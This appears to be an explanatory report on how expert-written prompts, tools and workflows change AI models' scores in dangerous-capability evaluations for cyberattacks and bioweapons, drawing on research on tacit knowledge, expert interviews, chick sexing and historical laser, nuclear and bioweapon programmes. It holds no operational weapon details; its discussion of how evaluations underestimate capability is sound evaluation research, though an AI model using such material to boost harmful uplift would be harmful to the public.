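# How expert-written scaffolding changes measured dangerous capabilities in AI evaluations

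## What capability evaluations measure and what expert-written scaffolding adds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or working on a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The score depends partly on the model and partly on its scaffolding, which consists of instructions, tools, and a program that carries out the model's actions and feeds back the results. A specialist in network security or virology can often write better instructions and build better tools than those in a default set-up. If these raise the score a lot, testers who used only the default set-up have underestimated what a skilled attacker could do with the same model.

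Capability evaluations test what a system can do, as opposed to its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have the skill to carry it out. The distinction is not sharp. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats capabilities as skills but acknowledges having no precise way to distinguish them from propensities.

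### What the tests are for and what form they take

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how a developer uses test results to decide whether a model needs safeguards. The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. Evaluators cannot ethically test the harmful act itself, so they choose proxy tasks. For example, they can check whether a model helps an amateur pass a written test on building a weapon. If the model does badly on the proxies, the developer can argue that it is safe to release because it lacks the ability. If the model does well, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to add safeguards. Because developers cannot test continuously, they also leave a margin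 by acting before a model reaches the threshold.

The simplest proxy is a question set. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes two private sets in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. The institute also gives models longer written tasks, in which they draft a full laboratory plan and graders mark it for feasibility.

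Agent tasks go further by giving the model access to a computer and requiring it to finish a job there. In cybersecurity, the usual agent task is a capture-the-flag exercise, a small puzzle in an isolated environment where the model must recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these exercises from cyber ranges, which are larger simulated networks built to resemble a real target. One of the AI Security Institute's ranges has nine flags that together make up a multi-step attack, so evaluators can see how far a model got as well as whether it finished.

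Trials with people measure how AI changes their performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines randomized controlled trials as experiments that randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and then compare how they do. The difference is usually called uplift, though organisations use the word inconsistently; OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. The sense that matters for misuse is how much better people do at a task with a model than without one.

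How much the set-up around the model matters depends on the evaluation format. A question set needs little more than a prompt. Agent tasks and cyber ranges cannot run without tools and a program to operate them. In a trial, the participant does much of the set-up's work by deciding what to ask and what to do with the answer, and may do it badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices access to several leading models for computer-based biology problems and found that the models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

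### The parts of a scaffold

A model's scaffold consists of the instructions, tools and memory that let it act, and the program that runs it in a loop. On each turn, the model either reasons further or picks an action, and the program executes the action and returns the result to the model. A baseline scaffold does little more than this. The simplest one in early experiments by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a short opening prompt and two tools, one for running system commands and one for running Python code (METR, 2024).

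An expert can add three things to this: written guidance, purpose-built tools, and a prescribed workflow. Suppose an accountant wants a model to audit a company's books. She can write guidance on which kinds of entry tend to hide mistakes. She can supply a tool that matches invoices to payments. She can also prescribe a workflow that requires the model to reconcile the bank balance before it looks at anything else, and to stop if the figures disagree.

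Guidance, tools and workflows demand different things from the expert. Guidance is limited to what she can put into words. A tool can contain know-how that the model never has to read or understand. A workflow may help even without specialist knowledge, simply because it makes the model plan before acting, so a gain from a workflow doesn't necessarily come from expertise. Published results often combine the effects of all three. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving its scaffold for cyber tasks and changed the instructions, a tool and the agent's overall design. Success on its development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, but readers can't tell from that figure how much each change contributed.

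Researchers use the word "elicitation" for three separate activities. Capability elicitation is work on a model after training to bring out its best performance. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes under this term better prompts, external tools, agent scaffolds and groups of models that criticise one another's answers. It cites research that estimates the benefit as comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Knowledge elicitation covers the methods for getting experts to reveal how they do their work, including tacit knowledge that they use but cannot fully state or have never stated. In the elicitation of expert judgement, researchers use a set procedure to collect experts' numerical estimates of uncertain quantities. Rodriguez and colleagues did a version of this when they asked participants to estimate the relative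 cost of each phase of past cyberattacks.

Expert-written scaffolding combines knowledge elicitation with capability elicitation. Someone has to draw out the expert's know-how, and that know-how then has to change how the model performs. Expert judgement is used at the end, when someone tries to estimate the probability of harm from a test score.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between two scores:

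gap = score with better elicitation − score with the baseline scaffold

To measure a scaffold's effect by comparing two scores, both must come from the same model, on the same tasks, with the same budget. Otherwise the difference may include other effects. In METR's early experiments on GPT-4, which used 195 moderately easy tasks and an equal allowance of text per task, the simplest scaffold succeeded 30% of the time and the most elaborate one 38%. With a margin of about 6 points either way on each score, the 8-point gap was not statistically significant. The same experiments recorded a much larger rise, from 5% to 30%, as OpenAI trained GPT-4 further. METR counted that as elicitation too, in a broad sense, but the rise doesn't measure the effect of scaffolds because the model itself had changed.

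The gap can also be negative, because a more complicated scaffold can do worse than a simple one. METR ran two publicly available scaffolds on the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold.

Two related terms are easy to confuse with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "evaluation gap" for the difference between AI systems' test results and their real-world performance, which is often worse. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) use "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the AI systems that academic papers tested and the ones readers assume the papers are about.

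### Points, percentages and odds

Studies report gains in units that look alike and are not. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's success rate from 30% to 40%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 − 30 | 10 points |
| Relative change | 10 ÷ 30 | about 33% |
| Odds ratio | (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.70) | about 1.56 |

All three describe the same result. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. A 30% success rate therefore means odds of 0.43, and a 40% rate means odds of 0.67. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.43.

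The significance of a gain in percentage points depends on the starting score. Rises from 1% to 11% and from 50% to 60% are both 10 points, but the first multiplies the success rate by eleven and the second by 1.2. Early scores in dangerous-capability testing are often near zero, so a gain that looks modest in points can mean that a model has gone from almost never succeeding to sometimes succeeding.

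Odds ratios cause the most trouble, because readers take them for ratios of success rates. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan than a group with the internet alone, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Take a success rate of 20% in the internet group, purely as an illustration. Multiplying 20% by 4.7 gives 94%, which is wrong. The correct calculation goes through the odds:

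- A 20% success rate means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
- Odds 4.7 times higher are 0.25 × 4.7 = 1.175.
- Converted back to a rate, that is 1.175 ÷ 2.175, or about 54%.

The ends of the interval would give success rates of about 41% and 66%. An increase from 20% to 54% is large, but nearly half the attempts still fail, whereas almost none would fail under the mistaken figure. From a base rate of 1%, the same odds ratio would raise the success rate to only about 4.5%. Readers therefore need the base rate as well as the odds ratio to know how often people succeed.

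### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do so with that scaffold, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the set-up got in the way. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) therefore separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures include those caused by a bug that cuts off the task instructions or by a refusal that a little further training would remove. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a real failure, at least until somebody finds a way round it. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet tested whether failures divide clearly into these two types.

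Evaluators can fix the spurious failures they notice, but they cannot try every prompt and tool that users might come up with after release, so a low score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR's later estimates of how long a task models can complete are also to be read as reasonable lower bounds. The AI Security Institute says that its own tests may underestimate the upper limit of models' abilities, because it often cannot fine-tune the models, does not give them as much computation as possible and does not always build a dedicated scaffold.

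More effort narrows the uncertainty, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that further improvement will always be possible and leaves open how much effort is enough. Its working standard is the effort a motivated bad actor would make, which varies because attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources.

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do on similar tasks, but only if the test is sound. If the model passes by luck, or because the answers were in its training data, the score overstates its ability. Success in a test may also not carry over to a real laboratory or a defended network.

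A high score with a strong scaffold has a different weakness, which is that it reflects both the model and the scaffold. Starace measured how much the scaffold can contribute by running five models in three general-purpose scaffolds on GAIA, a set of everyday assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The baseline scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the structure of the scaffolds may not account for the whole difference. None of the three scaffolds contained a specialist's knowledge, but the result still shows that when two models are tested in different scaffolds, a difference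 in their scores may come from the scaffolds.

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that omits how testers elicited the performance is a claim about "a testing configuration". By their count, only about a fifth of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether testers had turned reasoning on.

Expert-written scaffolding makes the problem worse because it may supply the capability being tested. Under METR's guidelines, a failure is spurious, and evaluators should fix it, if the model lacked a fact that would help on every task, such as today's date, but real if the model lacked a hint that only one task needs. Much expert guidance falls between these cases because it is useful across one field but not outside it. If a model succeeds only after a virologist tells it what to watch for, it has shown that it can use a virologist's advice. Whether that is dangerous depends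 on whether an attacker has such advice or could get it from the model.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research bear on how much expert knowledge adds, and they answer different questions.

- Studies of experts at work compare what people say about their methods with what they do. They can show how much know-how is likely to be missing from written guidance, though not whether a model needs it.
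- Histories of laboratories and weapons programmes show whether other people could succeed from written instructions. The cases are few, and money, equipment and organisation varied along with the instructions.
- Scaffold comparisons on a fixed model are the only direct measurement of the elicitation gap. Each holds for the models and tasks in it.
- Randomised trials with people can show that access to AI caused a change in performance. The finding applies to that group of participants, that task and those versions of the models.
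- Reports of real attacks establish that somebody did something with a working scaffold against a real target. They have no comparison group, so they cannot show what the attackers would have managed with a plainer set-up or with no AI.
- Experts' estimates cover the step that no test can reach, from a score to the likelihood of harm. They record what informed people believe, and their value depends on how well those people judge.

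## What experts leave out when they explain their work

An expert who writes guidance for an AI model can include only what she can put into words. Long before language models existed, psychologists and computer scientists were studying how much of their knowledge experts could express. Much of this work began with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions by applying many if-then rules. Universities and companies built them in the 1970s and 1980s for jobs such as medical diagnosis. A programmer interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on test cases, and went back to the specialist when it got them wrong.

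### The bottleneck in expert systems

The interviews turned out to be the hard part. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led some of the earliest projects, called acquiring knowledge the field's bottleneck. D'Agapeyeff's *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* cites a 1987 paper by the psychologist Robert Hoffman in reporting that AI researchers widely regarded the work as "extremely onerous". D'Agapeyeff, whose company built such systems for businesses, agreed that it often was, but thought it could be anything from fairly simple to virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the kind of expertise.

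In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain why experts' knowledge is hard to collect. Facts and procedures are specific to a field, so interviewers have to start again for each new one. Manuals are easier to get than experts, but they are often inadequate. Even a full catalogue of rules does not amount to skill, just as grammar and vocabulary do not amount to fluency in a language. Part of what is missing is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

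Finding the right person to interview is also hard. The most skilled people tend to be the busiest, and some dislike talking about their work. Organisations often judge expertise by rank or years of service, which may have little to do with who is best at the job.

### Whether people can report how they decide

Even if the builders find the right expert and she is willing to talk, her account may still be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Some participants did not notice what had influenced them. Others noticed it but did not realise that it had affected their response, and some were unaware that they had responded at all. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people in this position are asked for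 their reasons, they give a plausible theory of what would cause such a response and sincerely mistake it for a memory. For instance, a doctor might make a diagnosis because of a patient's colour and later credit a test result that only confirmed it.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the reliability of verbal reports depends on what people report and when. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only has to say what she is already thinking, but someone who explains a decision afterwards has to reconstruct it and may fill the gaps with theory. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, a later discussion of the dispute, quotes Ericsson and Simon's 1984 verdict that verbal reports should again count as "a rich source of data", and contrasts it with Nisbett and Wilson's "most pessimistic view". The two positions differ more in tone than in substance,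 since both give reasons to distrust an expert who explains, after the event, why she did something.

Klein and MacGregor point out that thinking aloud works best on unfamiliar problems, which people solve slowly and deliberately. Experts respond to familiar problems quickly and automatically, so they may have few thoughts to voice. Klein and MacGregor also warn interviewers about asking "why", because the question encourages people to elaborate on reasoning that never took place. Thinking aloud is hard to use in emergencies, because nobody can schedule them and the people involved are usually unwilling to give a running commentary.

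### How the interviews work

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts do and the judgements behind it. In *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, Yates and Feldon (2011) put the number of versions in the literature at more than 100. They complained that researchers usually classify the methods by procedure instead of by what they achieve, which makes it hard to tell which work best.

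Hoffman and Shadbolt, in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, sort the methods into three groups. An analyst can study the tasks that experts usually perform, interview them, or set artificial tasks that reveal their reasoning without asking about it. The artificial tasks avoid some of the trouble with self-report. In one of them, which Klein and MacGregor describe, the analyst varies the information in a series of cases, records the expert's judgement of each, and fits an equation:

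judgement = (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + …

The equation's weights show how much each piece of information, or cue, contributes to its prediction of the expert's judgements. The equation can predict these judgements well without describing how she reaches them, and the analyst has to know beforehand which cues to include.

Most cognitive task analysis relies on interviews. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recommends starting with manuals and textbooks, so that the analyst doesn't waste an expert's time on basics. In an earlier study of people who interpret aerial photographs, Hoffman learned standard concepts, such as what limestone is, before questioning the specialists. The analyst then asks the expert to walk through a recent case step by step, draws up a timeline, and has the expert correct it. They go through the timeline again, and the analyst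 asks about each entry, such as what information the expert needed at that point, whether the case resembled others she had seen, and whether her judgement had ever conflicted with the instruments. If the expert says that she just knew, the analyst takes this as a sign of a missing step and asks again.

The critical decision method is a more focused interview of this type, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed while studying fire commanders. Its rationale is that expertise is hard to see in routine cases, where the expert acts automatically, and absent from completely new ones, where she is a beginner like everyone else. The interviewer therefore asks about difficult incidents that she handled well only because of her experience. Klein and MacGregor set out the procedure:

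1. The expert chooses an incident, usually from the previous three months, in which somebody less experienced might have failed.
2. She tells the whole story. The interviewer listens and interrupts only to clear something up.
3. Together they build a timeline of what happened and what she could see or hear at each point, often with a map.
4. The interviewer marks the decision points, where she could have acted differently. These include options that she never considered but a novice might have taken.
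5. The interviewer goes back over these points with prepared questions about cues, goals, similar past incidents, information she wished she had, and the mistakes a less experienced officer would probably make.

The questions can bring out details missing from the first account. One commander had ordered a crowd to move back from a fire because he remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard fell into the street after its supports burned away. Another, working out how to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered and rejected a harness and a second standard piece of equipment, then settled on a ladder belt, without ever comparing the three side by side. Klein and MacGregor say that experts in the field rarely reported considering more than one option at a time. Asking this commander why he preferred the belt to the harness would invite him to describe a comparison he had not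 made.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) gives an example of the knowledge these methods are meant to draw out. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have to catch a dangerous bowel disease early, but each of its early signs is likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay. Experienced nurses track small changes over time and notice when they begin to cluster. Militello found that the instructional literature did little to help new nurses learn to do this. Textbooks can therefore leave out the same knowledge that experts leave out of their ordinary explanations, and reading more textbooks will not supply it.

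The problem that Nisbett and Wilson raised also applies to the critical decision method, because it depends on memory. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that vivid or recent events come to mind too easily. They also found that the cues behind quick recognition were the hardest thing to obtain, as with virtually every other method. An interviewer cannot tell from the transcript whether a cue guided the decision or only seems in hindsight as if it should have. The practical check is to teach the cue to someone else and see whether that person gets better at the task.

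Capturing what experts know takes a lot of time. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (2026), which shows current practice in surgery, typically calls for more than 15 experts, and the analysis is expected to take three to six months. Militello (2026), looking back on more than 30 years of research, describes a simplified set of methods, published in 1998, for practitioners with no training in cognitive psychology.

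### Counting the omissions

Articles about training often state that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they explain a procedure. The figure comes from small studies of surgeons, and it seems more meaningful than it is unless the reader knows how the researchers counted decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons in Los Angeles, all with reputations as outstanding teachers, as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and was invited to add anything missing. One researcher then interviewed all three at length and used their answers to write a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions, such as whether the patient's bowel is clean enough to continue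 and how hard it is safe to push. An item on either list counted as an omission if it did not come up in the recorded teaching.

The three surgeons described 43%, 38% and 25% of the decisions, so on average they left out about 65%. They mentioned more of the steps, between 46% and 61%, but their scores fell to between 26% and 50% when the researchers gave credit only for explaining how to perform a step. The paper gives the number of decisions as 16 in the abstract and 14 in the methods section. Sixteen fits the results better, since 25% of 14 would be three and a half decisions.

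These surgeons thought aloud while they worked, as Ericsson and Simon recommended, but still left out most of the decisions. Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to automation. After years of practice, people stop attending to the separate parts of a task and then find them hard to report. Treating a patient may also have left the surgeons little attention for commentary.

A weakness of this design is that it measured three people's teaching against a standard that came from the same three people. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study from the same university, partly addressed this by recruiting three more surgeons to help establish the full list of steps. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck. The three surgeons who taught it left out 73% of the decisions, 71% of the relevant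 clinical knowledge and 51% of the actions. But the list contained only five decisions, so the 73% represents about 11 omissions out of a possible 15.

In the same study, surgeons who first described the operation from memory covered on average 20 of the 46 items on the list, or 44%. With the interviewer's prompts, they reached 31 items, or 66%, but about a third of the list was still missing after a structured interview with an expert who was trying to help.

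Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, interviewed ten trauma surgeons separately about inserting a temporary shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory and omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Five others described it with instruments and visual aids, which made their accounts of the steps more complete. The researchers chose the remaining surgeon at random for a full cognitive task analysis. Clark and colleagues report that this interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon had the full analysis, some of the difference may be due to that surgeon.

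The three studies agree fairly well, but only ten surgeons across them explained a procedure without special help. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a 2019 review, nevertheless generalizes the result to medical experts, stating that they typically fail to describe about 70% of the critical decisions. It also describes the gain from prompting as 22% more steps, but the rise from 44% to 66% is 22 percentage points.

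The figure may overstate how much experts cannot say. Some items on the colonoscopy checklist are routine, such as obtaining consent and checking that the equipment works, and a teacher might skip them because the learner already knows them. Speech is also less complete than writing, because an author can reread a draft and fill in gaps, which a surgeon in the middle of an operation cannot do.

In another respect, the figure is too low. The researchers could count an omission only if someone had put the missing item into words, so the percentages exclude know-how that no surgeon managed to express in any interview.

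### Whether the recovered knowledge helps learners

A fuller account of a procedure is worth the effort only if people learn more from it. Colleen Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined the available studies in a 2013 meta-analysis of training built on cognitive task analysis. The neonatal review gives the overall effect as a Hedges's g of 0.871. This measure expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread of their scores:

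g = (average score with the new training − average score with the comparison training) ÷ standard deviation

with a small correction for studies that have few participants. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, an effect of 0.87 means that the average learner with the new training does better than about 81% of those in the comparison group. By the usual standards in education this is a large effect.

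The benefit of teaching based on cognitive task analysis may not come from the experts' extra knowledge. Researchers who do such an analysis often design better lessons too, and the comparison group gets neither the extra knowledge nor the better design. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* tried to separate the two by analysing the content of both versions of the teaching in an ongoing experiment. The more specific information from the interviews explained significantly more of the benefit than the choices about how to present it. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that the content matters.

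### The sexing of day-old chicks

Hatcheries that sell laying hens need to separate females from males within hours of hatching, long before the birds look different. Professional sexers examine a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. They sort around 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, and look at each for about half a second. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide, and say they simply see that a chick is male or female. Philosophers and psychologists have used the skill as a standard example of knowledge that people have but cannot express.

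Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of an expert chick sexer's skill they could put on one page. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 published photographs. The researchers then examined the circled areas themselves and noticed a bump that bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the difference and showed it to Carlson, who agreed that it was the distinguishing feature.

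The expert supplied the location, but two vision researchers supplied the description used in the rule. Biederman had a theory that people recognise objects mainly by differences that hold from any angle, such as bulging versus hollow, so he knew what kind of feature to look for. Some professionals had already been describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of those the researchers interviewed could remember seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

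Biederman and Shiffrar recruited 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about the task and had them judge the 18 photographs, half of which showed males. Half the participants then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, which told them where to look and compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon and one of the female shapes to an upside-down pine tree. All 36 then judged the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also judged them.

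| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Estimate if each type appeared as often as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who took the test twice without instruction went from 59% to 54%, so practice does not explain the gain. The pattern of errors is even more convincing. Before instruction, the correlation between which pictures novices found hard and which ones professionals found hard was only 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two random halves of the professionals. The novices had apparently begun to use the same feature as the experts, and to make mistakes on the same pictures because of it. Comparing errors in this way is a much better check on an elicited rule than the expert's agreement that it sounds right.

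Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match the professionals in a hatchery after a minute's reading. The photographs in the test came from articles about rare and difficult types, while professionals normally handle a live bird, whose tissue they can press to make the shape clearer. Professionals also work at speed, and holding and opening a chick without hurting it takes a manual skill that the instruction sheet did not teach. The professionals estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and several years to learn the rarest types.

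The experiment separates parts of the skill that look the same to an observer. The basic visual distinction had gone unstated, but it was easy to state once somebody looked for it with the right question in mind. The rare types are harder to cover, though Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of labelled pictures might speed up the learning considerably. The handling probably has to be learned through practice. Experts who say they cannot explain what they do may be right about some parts of the work and wrong about others, and an evaluator cannot tell which from that statement alone.

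### What an expert's document is likely to lack

Experts are also poor judges of what their readers need. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The most expert made the worst predictions. They underestimated the time, and techniques for correcting the bias helped little. *Lessons from a pilot project in cognitive task analysis* (Walker and von Bergmann, 2015) compared dental instructors with students who had recently learned a procedure, focusing on its most demanding moments. It identified possible blind spots in the instructors' teaching and suggested that the trained students could help teach beginners. The most senior specialist available may therefore not be the best person to write instructions, or at least should not write them alone.

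An expert who rereads her own guidance may not notice what is missing, because her attention goes to what is on the page. Klein and MacGregor cite research on a similar effect, in which people who were given an outline of a problem judged it more complete than it was.

Experts also leave some knowledge out of documents even though they could explain it. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would clear by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she expected no take-offs until after lunch. Her rule was hardly suited to an official procedure. Hoffman adds that people in complex jobs commonly depart from their procedures, and they may prefer not to write that down.

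Guidance that an expert writes for an AI model is therefore likely to be incomplete, and the expert is unlikely to know where. Interviews recover part of what is missing, and so can an outsider who knows what kind of pattern to look for. How much the gaps matter depends on the system that uses the guidance. An expert system contained only the rules its builders had entered, so it could not fill in anything they left out. A language model has textbooks in its training data and can fill in many routine steps, but the textbooks may not contain the subtler cues, as the neonatal nurses found.

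An afternoon of prompt writing by a specialist is far less work than the 30 or more hours a trained analyst would spend on an hour's worth of expertise. If the prompt barely changes the model's score, the specialist's knowledge may be of little use to the model, or the specialist may have left most of it out of the prompt.

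## Skills that written instructions did not transfer: laboratories and weapons programmes

Experts leave a lot out of their explanations, but the gaps may not matter if a capable reader can fill them. Sociologists and historians have studied physicists who tried to copy an instrument from published papers, and people working for governments that wanted to reproduce a weapon from a design or a protocol. Most needed years of their own experiments or direct help from someone who had already done the work. Some biosecurity researchers infer that an amateur with instructions from an AI model would get stuck in the same way, while others think that inference is falsely reassuring.

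### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, was a physical chemist before he turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, he noted, people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how.

The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because its holder is keeping it secret or doesn't realise that anyone else needs it. Somatic knowledge is bodily, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle. A physicist can write equations for balancing, but they don't help a child learn to ride. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. A cyclist in traffic, for instance, has to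 know what drivers expect of her. In a review of the book, Keith Taber explains that Collins sees individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society.

A specialist who writes guidance for an AI model can include relational knowledge if she notices that she has it. Somatic knowledge hardly matters to an agent that works entirely through a computer, but it may matter a lot to a person following a model's advice in a laboratory. The case histories are therefore more relevant to biological weapons than to cyberattacks.

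### Copying the TEA laser

Collins based his early work on the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 but kept it secret for two years. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed the North American laboratories that had helped them (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one using only written sources, including internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve links he mapped between laboratories involved somebody moving to another laboratory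 for a long period. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done the work but gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

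Other gaps were unintentional, because the builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a wire. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy component on the bench, which made the wire from it too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the component held close to the laser on a metal frame, so they built a frame too, which they could do without knowing why it was there.

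Expert advice can also slow people down by including unnecessary requirements. One laboratory shared equations for the shape of a laser part and gave the impression that it had to be made very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, a third laboratory had filed the part roughly to shape and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, but the universities saw each other as rivals.

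Collins called the field unusually suitable for his argument, because it was new and physicists had not learned the relevant skills in their training. He also did not rule out that a laboratory could succeed from publications alone. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, and one American laboratory was trying to follow it, but had begun by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins (2001) lists later studies that found tacit knowledge also affected biological procedures and veterinary surgery.

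### Nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) took the argument much further. It claimed that if weapons designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. The textbooks and diagrams would survive, but anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

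A version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* sets out three kinds of evidence. One is the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Much of the basic physics was known before it opened, and some physicists expected the design work to be easy. The first plan called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, largely because engineering problems that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

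The second kind of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers.

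Finally, they looked at how nuclear weapons spread. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

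None of this isolates the effect of missing know-how. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Missing know-how does not easily explain the British delay, because Britain had people with direct experience. Iraq searched the literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment abroad, but had no weapon by 1991. MacKenzie reports that a lack of skilled staff held the programme back, but Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

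MacKenzie and Spinardi described their evidence as strongly suggestive but not conclusive, and gave three reasons not to overstate it. People working in later programmes know that the task is possible, which those in the first did not. Some of the skills exist in civilian industry. And every well-documented programme had aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so the record does not rule out that a cruder weapon could be made with less skill.

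### Biological weapons

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a bioweapons programme can fail even with both expertise and information, because success also depends on how managers organise the work. She is a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Her later book of the same name compares the large American and Soviet programmes with three smaller secret ones, run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

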